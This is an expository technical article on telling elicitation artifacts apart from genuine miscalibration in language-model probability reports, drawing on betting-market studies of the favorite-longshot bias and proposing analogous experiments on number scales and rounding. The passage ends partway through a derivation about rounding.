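# Separating elicitation artifacts from genuine miscalibration in language model probability estimates

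## What a reported probability measures, and where errors can enter

A language model can assign a probability to almost any statement, such as that a bill will pass, that a patient will fall ill, or that its own answer to a sum is right. Forecasters, doctors and automated systems can rely on these probabilities only if they match how often the events happen, and often they don't. An *elicitation artifact* is an error in a reported probability caused by how someone asked for the number or how software produced or processed it. *Genuine miscalibration* is a mismatch between the probabilities a model acts on and how often the events happen, and it remains when the method of measurement changes.

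Suppose a model reports a 5% probability for each of a thousand events, and ten of them happen. The reports are five times too high. The model may overestimate rare events, or its estimates may be near 1% but come out as 5% because it writes numbers in steps of five or because its training favors cautious-sounding figures. If 5% is only the average report, the model may have written 1% nearly every time. A program that replaces each unreadable answer with 50% would raise the average from 1% to 5% if about one answer in twelve were unreadable.

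### How a model produces a probability

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% at $T=1$, 98% at $T=0.5$ and 73% at $T=2$. Decoding then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities.

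Researchers can ask a model to state a probability, which gives a *verbalized probability*, or compute a *token probability* from its logits. For yes-or-no questions, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 3% and "no" has 57%, the result is 5%. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities. Because this product gets smaller as the answer gets longer, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

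A written number also consists of tokens. When a model prints "95", each digit comes from a distribution over digits, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that the usual practice is to record the digit and discard the distribution. The terminology tables in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) list the next-token probability and the printed probability as separate observations, and distinguish both from the probability that the evidence supports.

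An answer's token probability can depend on the prompt, which is a reason not to treat it as the model's true confidence and the written number as only a description of it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text before it. The mean token probability of the same answers was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced them.

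### Calibration and the scores that measure it

Reports are calibrated if, among all events that receive the report $p$, a fraction $p$ occur: $\Pr(Y=1 \mid R=p)=p$. This property applies only to a collection of reports, and it is a weaker requirement than it seems. A model that puts 70% on every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, though its confidence does not help identify the wrong answers.

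Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ reports into bins, takes the gap between the mean report $\bar p_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert$$

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, state a probability for each, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 problems that passed an audit, the mean stated probability was .617, and the model solved nine (.103).

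| Stated probability | Problems | Mean report | Share solved | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50–.59 | 42 | .525 | .048 | .230 |
| .60–.69 | 19 | .621 | .053 | .124 |
| .70–.79 | 17 | .724 | .176 | .107 |
| .80–.89 | 8 | .825 | .375 | .041 |
| .90–.99 | 1 | .900 | .000 | .010 |

The contributions add up to .513 before rounding. Every bin here errs in the same direction, but the formula drops the sign, so the same ECE could come from a model that is uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic, or neither, as *OptimismBench* (2026) points out. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model can also get an ECE of zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, even though that report doesn't distinguish one question from another. For the model that gives 5% to 1% events, ECE is only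 .04, which looks harmless.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the reports, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Reporting 50% every time gives a Brier score of .25, and the mathematical forecasts did worse, at .351. Scores for rare events can be low even when the forecasts are miscalibrated. Reporting 5% for events with a 1% chance scores .0115, while reporting 1% scores .0099. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) therefore compares models with a constant forecast at the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes". On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, four of Anthropic's Claude models scored between .183 and .192, against about .216 for the constant forecast. The paper also uses Murphy's decomposition, which splits the Brier score into reliability (the calibration error) minus resolution (how well the reports separate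 likely events from unlikely ones) plus uncertainty (how evenly the outcomes divide). For the constant 5% forecast, this is .0016 − 0 + .0099 = .0115.

The log score of a report is

$$S = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

and values closer to zero are better. The 5% reports average −.081, where 1% would average −.056. So the same mistake raises the log penalty by 44% and the Brier penalty by only 16%, and the difference matters for anyone who studies tail probabilities, meaning those below roughly 5% or above 95%. The log penalty has no ceiling: a report of zero for an event that happens costs infinitely much. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual probability.

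None of these scores describes the shape of an error. The calibration slope does. It is the coefficient $b$ in

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{event frequency}) = a + b \cdot \operatorname{logit}(\text{report}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $a$ is near zero, a slope above 1 means that reports are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) fitted this line to trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, where a contract pays a dollar if an event occurs and its price serves as a probability. Political contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 1.83 a week before they resolved. With $a$ set to zero, that slope means a contract priced at 70 cents had about an 83% chance of paying out.

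Estimating a calibration slope precisely requires many outcomes. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a language model's risk estimates for a complication of brain hemorrhage and reported a slope of 0.81 for the first phase, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.18. That interval is compatible with reported probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough.

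Recalibration adjusts reported probabilities with a function, usually one fitted to past outcomes. Platt scaling uses the straight line in log-odds above, while isotonic regression allows any curve that never decreases. Sometimes researchers fix the slope in advance. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) multiplied log-odds by √3, which turns 5% into 0.6%, and their Brier score improved from .1140 to .1076. Isotonic regression, fitted to the other questions in the same benchmark, brought it to .1097. Not every forecaster needs such a correction. When Yuan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, its Brier score got 1.7% worse. A single model may also need different corrections for different kinds of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tends to be overconfident on Polymarket questions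 and underconfident on questions from an economic database. A correction that works shows that the reports had a regular error, but it doesn't show where the error arose.

### Three errors that look alike

Reports of 5% for 1% events fix one point on the calibration line, and many lines pass through one point. Two of them make opposite claims about likely events:

| Report | Frequency if $a=0$, $b=1.56$ | Frequency if $a=-1.65$, $b=1$ |
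|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 99% | 78% |

The middle column shows *compression*, in which small probabilities come out too high and large ones too low. The right-hand column shows an upward shift, in which all probabilities come out too high. Small probabilities are overstated in both cases, so a study of only rare events can't establish that the errors are due to compression.

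Both compression and shift occur in practice. Alur and colleagues describe compression, with forecasts of about 0.6 for events whose real chance is nearer 0.85. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Google's Gemini had a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of −0.93 on held-out data, which is a shift without compression. A stated risk of 50% corresponded to a frequency of about 28%. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also found that calibration curves often lay entirely above or entirely below the diagonal. The pattern can depend on the prompt. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models were typically overconfident about likely events, but two Claude Sonnet models that had to present the forecast as a story gave about 50% to events that happened 80%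 of the time.

A model that is overconfident in its own answers overestimates the probability of a different event, that its answer is right. Wang and colleagues sampled responses to mathematical problems from three open models. Fewer than one response in twenty stated confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at high values even when the answers were wrong. This result doesn't show whether the same models are overconfident when they forecast elections. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected both outcome probabilities and self-reported confidence for football matches. The probabilities for win, draw and loss showed no consistent bias. Accuracy rose with self-reported confidence, from 49.8% in the least confident group to 73.1% in the most confident, but that confidence was not a calibrated probability of being right.

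The word "overconfident" makes the confusion worse, because it can mean a slope below 1 or an average confidence above the average accuracy. The conjecture experiment shows how far these can come apart. ChatGPT's confidence was far too high on average, but between the .50s and the .80s the log-odds of success rose about 1.7 times as fast as the log-odds of the reports. That is a slope *above* 1. (The estimate is rough: it rests on two successes among 42 problems and three among eight.)

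### The measurement chain

Between the world and a calibration score lie seven steps, and each can add an error of its own.

1. Evidence: the facts in the prompt, in search results and in what the model learned in training. On 64 prediction markets that later closed, Alur and colleagues got a Brier score of .100 with web search and .361 without it.
2. Internal estimate: the probability that the model's computation arrives at from that evidence, whether or not it ever writes a number. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained small classifiers on a forecasting model's internal activations and obtained much better calibrated confidence than the model stated.
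3. Choice of a number: the mapping from the estimate to something the model tends to write. Alur and colleagues saw models give 0.95 where the outcome was already certain, on the ground that something unexpected might happen.
4. Decoding: the selection of particular digits from the distribution over digits.
5. Parsing: the extraction of the number from the text. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replaces an unusable forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes, which on a yes-or-no question means 50%. Li and colleagues instead drop unreadable answers, and one Claude model kept only 1,152 of some 1,500 questions.
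6. Averaging: the combination of several answers into one. Nine reports of 1% and a single stray 41% average to 5%.
7. Scoring: the comparison with outcomes, including the decision about what counts as one. On the raw list of conjectures the success count was 13 of 100. It became 9 of 87 after Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that already had solutions and questions with faulty wording.

Scoring can also mislead when outcomes are correlated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a series of coin flips that are all biased in the same direction, which a hidden fair coin decides. Before any flip, the right forecast for each is 50%, but after the flips, a forecaster who bet everything on the correct direction will almost surely have outscored the calibrated one.

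Some benchmarks hold the evidence fixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives every model the same news and market data, so that differences between models cannot come from their searches. It then interprets the printed number as the model's belief, which assumes that no error enters between the estimate and the report.

Here, *belief* means the probability that best accounts for what a model does across tasks, including the numbers it writes, the answers it prefers and the risks it takes. The term doesn't imply consciousness, and if no single probability accounts for the behavior, the model has no single belief. This is a real possibility. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when the penalties for mistakes were so heavy that, given their stated confidence, abstaining was the better choice. Formal tests of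 belief build on such comparisons between what models state and what they choose.

### Why outcomes cannot locate the error

The middle of the chain fits in one line:

$$\text{report} = g(\text{estimate}) + \text{noise}$$

The function $g$ covers every systematic change between the internal estimate and the final number, including changes from choosing a number, decoding, parsing or averaging. Noise covers whatever varies from one run to the next. The evidence is used before $g$ applies, and scoring happens once the probability has been reported.

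If a model's reports show a slope of 1.56, its estimates could be exactly right, with $g$ dividing their log-odds by 1.56 to produce the reports. Or $g$ could change nothing, and the estimates themselves could be too close to 50% by the same factor in log-odds. In both cases, events reported at 5% happen 1% of the time, and events reported at 95% happen 99% of the time. The joint distribution of reports and outcomes is the same, so every score in this section is too, and more resolved questions would not help tell the two cases apart.

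Random noise spreads the reports more widely than the estimates behind them, which by itself pushes the slope below 1. Compression and noise in $g$ can therefore offset each other, so a slope close to 1 does not prove that every step in the chain is free of error.

Knowing the right answer does not by itself show whether an error lies in the model's estimate or in how the prompt elicited it. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) describes a case in which a reference calculation from five pieces of evidence favored state A, but the model's token probabilities went almost entirely to state B. The prompt contained two phrases that literally suggested B. The model may have misjudged the evidence, or the wording may have pulled the tokens toward B regardless of its estimate.

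To distinguish elicitation artifacts from genuine miscalibration, a researcher has to change $g$, the mapping from the model's estimate to its reported probability, while keeping the evidence fixed, or else measure the estimate in a second way. A different number scale or decoding rule, for instance, would change $g$. If the reports then change, some of the error comes from the measurement. This inference can fail because a new prompt may also change how the model reasons, which would change the estimate as well as $g$.

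Betting markets have the same difficulty. Their best-known anomaly is the favorite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely winners return less on average than bets on likely ones, so the odds overstate small chances. Le lists several possible causes, including appetite for risk, misjudged probabilities, unequal information and the market's mechanics. Le warns against assuming any one cause without evidence from the market in question.

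## How betting research separates the effect of the rules from mistaken beliefs

American racetracks don't set the odds on a horse. They pool all the money that people bet, keep a fraction $t$ (the track take), and divide the rest among those who backed the winner. This system is parimutuel betting. If $W$ is the whole pool and $w_i$ is the amount bet on horse $i$, each dollar on that horse pays

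$$\frac{(1-t)W}{w_i}$$

if the horse wins. The horse's share of the pool, $s_i = w_i/W$, plays the role of a reported probability. A horse that wins with probability $p_i$ returns $(1-t)p_i/s_i$ per dollar on average. If all shares match the true chances, every bet therefore returns $1-t$, the benchmark that Whelan (2026) gives in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets*. A horse that returns less has attracted too much money.

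The psychologist Richard Griffith compared odds with results in 1949. The odds predicted winners well, but favorites won more often than the odds implied and longshots less often. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) measured this pattern in 6.4 million starts by horses in US races from 1992 to 2001. Betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5% of the money, betting at random lost 23%, and betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost 61%. (Odds of 100/1 promise a profit of $100 on a $1 bet.)

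With a take of 17%, a horse at exactly 100/1 has 0.82% of the pool, but a 61% loss on bets at those odds means it wins only 0.39% of the time. A favorite with 40% of the pool wins about 46% of the time. In a race with many runners, the odds therefore switch from overstating a horse's chances to understating them at a probability well below 50%.

The bias does not always occur, and Snowberg and Wolfers cite two studies that found none in more than 5,000 races in Hong Kong. Where it does occur, bettors may overestimate small chances, or they may judge the chances correctly and accept worse returns for the possibility of a large win. The market's rules can also move the odds, even when bettors' beliefs are correct.

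### Distortions from the rules alone

Tracks round payoffs down, a practice called breakage. Suppose a track keeps 17% and pays in steps of ten cents per dollar bet:

| Share of pool | Exact payoff | Rounded payoff | Cut from rounding | Probability inferred from rounded payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.383 | 1.30 | 6.0% | 63.8% |
| 2% | 41.50 | 41.50 | none | 2.0% |

If both shares match the true chances, bets on the favorite return 78 cents per dollar and bets on the longshot return 83 cents. A researcher who works back from the rounded payoff would expect the favorite to win 63.8% of the time, but it would win only 60%. In this example, breakage makes favorites look overbet, the reverse of the usual bias. *Bookmaker and Pari-Mutuel Betting* (2008) reaches the same conclusion about parimutuel markets, but finds that the increments in which bookmakers quote odds produce the usual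 bias. Breakage also can't explain the losses on extreme longshots, because it takes less than ten cents from each payoff, which at 100/1 is less than 0.1%.

Two studies tested this effect using data from real races. In *Breakage and betting market efficiency*, Busche and Walls (2001) analyzed over 20,000 races and found that evidence of inefficiency, meaning unequal average returns, varied systematically with expected breakage. They warn that ignoring breakage may lead researchers to reject efficiency too readily. In the example, too, rounding alone made the two returns unequal.

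The direction of the error is harder to determine. In *Broken odds and the favourite-longshot bias in parimutuel betting*, Walls and Busche (2003) compared tests using rounded odds with tests using exact odds. Rounding biased the test statistics for favorites downward, and they conclude that earlier studies may have overstated the favorite-longshot bias.

The meaning of "downward" depends on the sign convention. If the statistic is actual wins minus the wins that the odds imply, the example also gives a downward shift, from zero to −3.8 percentage points. But the usual bias makes that statistic positive for favorites, so the shift would lead a study to understate the bias. If the statistic is implied wins minus actual wins, a downward shift would overstate the bias, but rounding in the example moves this statistic up. The example therefore doesn't show both a downward shift and an overstated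 bias under either convention. The arithmetic supports the first convention and an understated bias.

Bettors may also respond to breakage. If the horse has a 60% chance of winning, people who notice the poor payoff will bet on it less, and once its share falls just below 59.3%, the payoff jumps to 1.40. The horse then wins slightly more often than its share implies. A study based on pool shares would find a small bias in the usual direction, even though everyone had judged the horse correctly.

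Bookmakers offer fixed odds, so the amounts bet need not determine the odds. *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) shows how the usual bias can arise in this setting when bettors disagree but are right on average. Suppose a favorite has a 70% chance of winning, and bettors' estimates range evenly from 60% to 80%. At fair odds, half of them back the favorite and half back the longshot. If the bookmaker cuts both payoffs by 10%, only 11% still back the favorite, while 33% still back the longshot. Because longshot backers are less sensitive to price, a bookmaker without competitors earns more by offering them worse odds.

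If estimates range evenly from $p-\sigma$ to $p+\sigma$ and the bookmaker's costs are a fraction $\mu$ of the money bet, the most profitable payoff per dollar is

$$O = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{p(p+\sigma)}}$$

With no costs and $\sigma = 0.1$, an outcome with an 80% chance pays 1.18 instead of the fair 1.25, and one with a 20% chance pays 4.08 instead of 5. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these payoffs imply probabilities of 77.6% and 22.4%. The odds are compressed even though the average belief is exactly right. Hegarty and Whelan argue that competition removes the effect, because rivals would offer longshot bettors better terms. But according to Whelan (2023), *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, the bias can also appear under competition if bookmakers dislike risk and bettors disagree.

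Long contracts add another distortion because they tie up money. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) model traders who value a dollar paid at the contract's end at only $1/b$ dollars today. A trader who believes that the event has probability $q$ buys at price $p$ only if $q > bp$, and sells only if $q < 1-b(1-p)$. With $b=1.1$ and a price of 80 cents, traders buy only if they believe the probability is above 88%, and sell only if they believe it is below 78%. The range in which they stay out extends eight points above the price but only two points below it, so if beliefs cluster around a single peak, more potential buyers than sellers drop out and the price falls toward 50 cents. At a price of 20 cents, the range extends further below the price than above it, and the price rises.

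Page and Clemen tested this with 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before a contract expired. This fits the model, but information also accumulates as the date approaches, which could improve prices even if the cost of waiting stayed the same. The model fails at the extremes. With $b=1.1$, it predicts that nobody will buy above 91 cents, yet people traded long contracts at such prices, and prices near 0 and 100 cents looked well calibrated.

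The cost of waiting also cannot explain the slope of 1.83 that Le found for political contracts on Kalshi a week before they resolved, because at a discount rate of 10% a year, a week's delay changes the value of a dollar by about 0.2%.

### The same events in two markets

A horse's chance of winning doesn't depend on where people bet on it, so researchers can compare the odds on the same horse in two markets. If the odds differ, the horse's chance can't be the reason. *Investigating the roots of the favourite–longshot bias* (Bruce and Johnson, 2000) used this design to study decisions on both the supply and demand sides of parallel betting markets. *Toward an explanation of the Favourite-Longshot bias* (Johnson and Bruce) analyzed UK races on which people could bet either in a parimutuel pool or with bookmakers.

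The reason may still be the people rather than the rules. In *An Examination of the Determinants of Biased Behaviour in a Market*, Bruce, Johnson and colleagues (2009) model why the bias differs between parallel sectors of the parimutuel market, which share a basic pricing mechanism.

Hegarty and Whelan compared two kinds of bets on 84,230 European football matches. Ordinary bets are on a home win, an away win or a draw, and the bookmakers who dominate this market often restrict customers who look for the best odds. Asian handicap bets subtract goals from the stronger team's score before settling, and the bookmakers who take most of them compete on odds. In the ordinary market, bets with an estimated 26% chance of winning lost 9.4% of the money staked, and those with a 48% chance lost 6.1%. Over the same range of probabilities, handicap bets lost 3.5% and 4.1%, so they did not show the bias.

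This is good evidence that the market's structure matters, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The matches were the same, but a handicap bet concerns the margin of victory, and professional gamblers favor the handicap market. The results for draws strengthen the case. In an even match, bettors who disagree about which team will win roughly agree about the chance of a draw. The disagreement model therefore predicts small losses on draws in such matches, and the data show this pattern, which a taste for risky bets gives no reason to expect.

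### Compound bets

Bets on the winner alone can't separate a love of risk from mistaken beliefs. Write $O$ for the odds on a horse with a true chance $p$. Snowberg and Wolfers set out the two explanations as

$$\text{risk-love: } p\,U(O) = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{misperception: } \pi(p)(O+1) = 1$$

where $U$ is the value that bettors place on winning at those odds and $\pi(p)$ is the chance that they perceive. For any observed odds and winning rates, a suitable $U$ fits the data exactly, and so does a suitable $\pi$. Outcomes alone can't locate the error in a language model's reports for the same reason.

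Snowberg and Wolfers looked for a second set of prices on which the explanations disagree. An exacta is a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. If $O_{B|A}$ is the odds on horse B to come second once A has won, the exacta's odds should be

$$\text{risk-love: } E_{AB} = U^{-1}\big(U(O_A)\,U(O_{B|A})\big)$$

$$\text{misperception: } E_{AB} = (O_A+1)(O_{B|A}+1)-1$$

Under misperception, bettors act as if a horse at 4/1 has a 20% chance of winning and a horse at 9/1 has a 10% chance. If the 4/1 horse wins, the 9/1 horse has a perceived chance of 10/80, or 12.5%, of finishing second. The perceived chance of that order is 20% times 12.5%, or 2.5%, which means odds of 39/1. For the reverse order, it is 10% times 20/90, or 2.2%, which means odds of 44/1. The average odds in the data were also 39/1 and 44/1.

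If bettors love risk, both exactas should have shorter odds. An exacta at 39/1 is much riskier than a bet on either horse to win, so bettors who like risk should accept a lower return on it, and an even lower one when the 9/1 horse has to come first. If bettors instead misperceive probabilities, the two orders should return about the same, because bets on horses between 4/1 and 9/1 all lose about 18%.

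Across 197,551 exactas, the misperception formula came closer to the actual price than the risk-love formula in 57.9% of cases. For 137,756 trifectas, which require the first three horses in order, it came closer in 71.1%. Snowberg and Wolfers also combined exactas with quinellas, which pay if two named horses finish first and second in either order. They used the prices of both bets to calculate the chance, under each theory, that the favorite of the two came first. The misperception predictions correlated positively with the actual results, while the risk-love predictions correlated negatively.

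The test rejects something narrower than "risk-love". Bettors who misjudge the exacta's overall probability, without working through it in stages, would also produce prices that follow the risk-love formula. The actual prices fit better with bettors making an error at each stage and carrying it into the compound bet. Misperception also leaves a lot unexplained. Its predictions for exactas were off by 28% on average, against 34% for risk-love, and neither theory fits the longest odds well.

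*Parallax and Tax* (2019) proposes that bettors' perceived chances come from the odds forecasts that racetracks print before betting starts. These forecasts have no formal effect on payoffs, but they are enough to create a favorite-longshot bias if some bettors believe them. The paper finds that the accuracy of a track's printed odds predicts the size of the bias there. On this account, the errors come from the information bettors are given, and explaining the bias doesn't require a general tendency to misjudge small probabilities.

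### Who buys at extreme prices

Polymarket's public records link each trade to an account, so researchers can see who buys longshots. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts. They found that even the direction of the longshot return depends on how one averages:

| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
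|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each event, with its related contracts combined | +4.1% | +0.39% |

Longshot returns were lower in events with many contracts and in events that attracted more longshot money. The first figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%.

Small probability errors at low prices look large when measured as returns. Buyers of longshots paid 1.17 cents on average, so a 19.3% loss corresponds to an error of 0.23 percentage points. The largest probability errors were in the middle of the price range. Contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often.

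Traders who favored longshots in the past kept buying them, but they did not bear most of the losses. They might be expected to do both if a special taste for longshots sustained the bias. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots made 26.6%, by value, of the following month's purchases below 10 cents. Their return was −22.0%, close to the −20.3% of other accounts, and their share of the losses was slightly smaller than their share of the spending. This is evidence against a distinct group of risk-lovers who bear most of the losses, but not against a mild taste for longshots that most traders share.

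The results are also hard to reconcile with a general tendency to misjudge probabilities, which should have appeared in sports contracts, the largest category by number. Those contracts showed no clear bias. Simple explanations based on the rules don't fit well either. Longshots lost money even in markets without reported fees and when buyers named their own price. They lost more in events where Polymarket's collateral rules made it cheaper to sell overpriced contracts, which should have reduced the losses. These comparisons involve different events, so they can't show what a change in the rules would do, but they make it unlikely that any one of these rules is responsible.

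Kalshi's records allow a different approach, which is to model both rules and beliefs and test whether both are necessary. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 contract prices from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. On Kalshi, a "maker" posts an offer and a "taker" accepts it. On average, makers lost 9.6% and takers lost 31.5%.

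Part of this gap comes from the rules. Takers paid a fee of $0.07P(1-P)$ on a contract with price $P$, which is 6.7% of the price at 5 cents but 0.35% at 95 cents. Takers also gave up the better price that a maker waits for. But makers also lost money on cheap contracts, even though they paid no fee.

In the model, traders disagree about an event with true probability $p$, and their average belief is

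$$\mu = p + \beta(0.5-p)$$

People with the most extreme beliefs become takers. If $\beta = 0$, meaning beliefs are right on average, makers should profit from the takers' errors, especially on cheap contracts, but the data show the opposite. The best-fitting versions of the model had $\beta$ between 0.06 and 0.12, so Bürgi and colleagues conclude that explaining the pattern requires both disagreement and a small overestimate of low probabilities.

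It is fair to call the effect "small" in the middle of the range, where $\beta=0.09$ turns a 20% chance into 22.7%. But the same $\beta$ turns a 1% chance into 5.4%, a large error for anyone who relies on tail probabilities.

The conclusion also depends on the model's assumptions. Bürgi and colleagues note that the failure at $\beta=0$ comes from assuming the same amount of disagreement at every probability. They also leave out Kalshi's restriction of prices to whole cents. A contract on an event with a 0.2% chance can't trade below one cent, so anyone who buys it loses at least 80% on average, whatever traders believe. Without this price floor in the model, some of those losses may be counted as the effect of biased beliefs, and the true $\beta$ could be smaller than the estimate.

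### From betting markets to language models

The exacta test carries over to language models with little change. Suppose a model's estimates are correct but its reports are compressed, so that it reports 20% for a 10% chance and 5% for a 1% chance. If one event has a 10% chance, and a second has a 10% chance given the first, the chance of both is 1% and the model reports 5%. Now suppose the model instead estimates each chance at 20% and reports its estimates faithfully. It multiplies them and reports 4%. Adding a third such event widens the relative gap, with the model reporting about 1.2% in the first case and 0.8% in the second.

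The researcher has to ask for each probability in a separate conversation, since otherwise the model may multiply the numbers it has already written. Detecting differences this small also requires many questions, and answers with decimals. As with the exactas, the test assumes that the joint estimate comes from combining the parts.

The analogy between markets and models has limits. A market price pools the judgments of many people with money at stake, whereas a model's report comes from one model with no money at stake. Repeated answers from one model vary, but they come from the same training and evidence, so their spread doesn't reflect differences in knowledge as disagreement between people can. A single report has no counterpart to a bookmaker's market power or to the cost of tying up money. It also has no obvious counterpart to a love of risk when nothing depends on the number, although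 researchers can look for one in experiments where models place bets.

Language models are in one respect easier to study than bettors, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times and change one condition at a time, while a race is run only once, with one crowd of bettors.

| Design in betting research | Experiment with a language model | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
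| Walls and Busche: exact and rounded odds | Compare the printed number with the average over all the numbers that the model could have printed | A gap comes from decoding or rounding |
| Bruce and Johnson: parallel markets | Supply the same evidence and ask for a percentage in one run and for odds in another | A difference comes from the format, or from reasoning that the format changed |
| Snowberg and Wolfers: compound bets | Ask separately for the chance of A, of B given A, and of both | A joint report equal to the product suggests that the estimates are distorted; a higher one suggests compression in reporting |
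| *Parallax and Tax*: printed odds of varying accuracy | Add, remove or change a suggested probability in the prompt | Reports that move with the suggestion show how much it influences the answer |
| Page and Clemen: time to expiry | Change only the date on which someone will announce a result that is already settled | The chance is the same, so any change comes from the wording |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe: buyers at extreme prices | Repeat each question and check which runs and which groups of questions produce the tail errors | A few stray runs suggest faulty decoding or parsing; errors in nearly every run suggest a systematic cause |
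| Bürgi and colleagues: a market model with and without biased beliefs | Fit random variation, the smallest number the model can write, and a bias term to the same answers | A bias term that stays above zero measures what the other two can't explain |

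## Rounding and the choice of number scale

Language models round the probabilities they write. The number scale is one of the easiest parts of $g$ to change, because a researcher can ask for confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 without changing the question or the evidence. Dai and Wang (2026) compared thirteen such scales in *Beyond 0–100*.

### How models use the numbers from 0 to 100

The six main models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two LLaMA-4 models from Meta and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. They answered 1,000 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), 1,319 math problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. After each answer, the model gave its confidence as a whole number. The prompt defined the bottom of the scale as no confidence at all and the top as absolute certainty.

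On the 0–100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Similarly, two older models in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) could rate machine translations with any number from 0 to 1, but they gave only multiples of 0.1.

People round as heavily. The Health and Retirement Study, a US survey of older adults, has asked for the percent chance of many future events. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analyzed its answers from 2002 to 2014. When the survey asked about the chance of living to 75, only 1.4% of some 56,000 responses were numbers other than multiples of five. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 5.8%. What sets the models apart is how often they repeat one number. The commonest response in the survey question was 50, with 22% of the total,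 while a single number made up between 36% and 68% of each model's answers. (The comparison is loose, since thousands of people were describing thousands of different lives.)

Models can write finer numbers when they have something to calculate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six model configurations problems about imperfect tests. If a test detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, and 1% of all cases are true, a positive result means a probability of

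$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} = 8.33\%$$

The models came close to the correct answers when asked for a percentage with decimals allowed, so the 0–100 scale doesn't prevent precise reports. Models seem to give one of a few round numbers when they have no formula for calculating an exact one.

### What rounding can explain

Suppose a model's estimate $q$ is calibrated and the model rounds it to the nearest multiple of $w$. Among events with the report $r$, the frequency equals the average of the estimates behind that report, and all of those lie within half a step of $r$:

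$$\lvert \Pr(Y=1 \mid R=r) - r \rvert = \lvert \mathbb{E}[q \mid R=r] - r \rvert \le \frac{w}{2}$$

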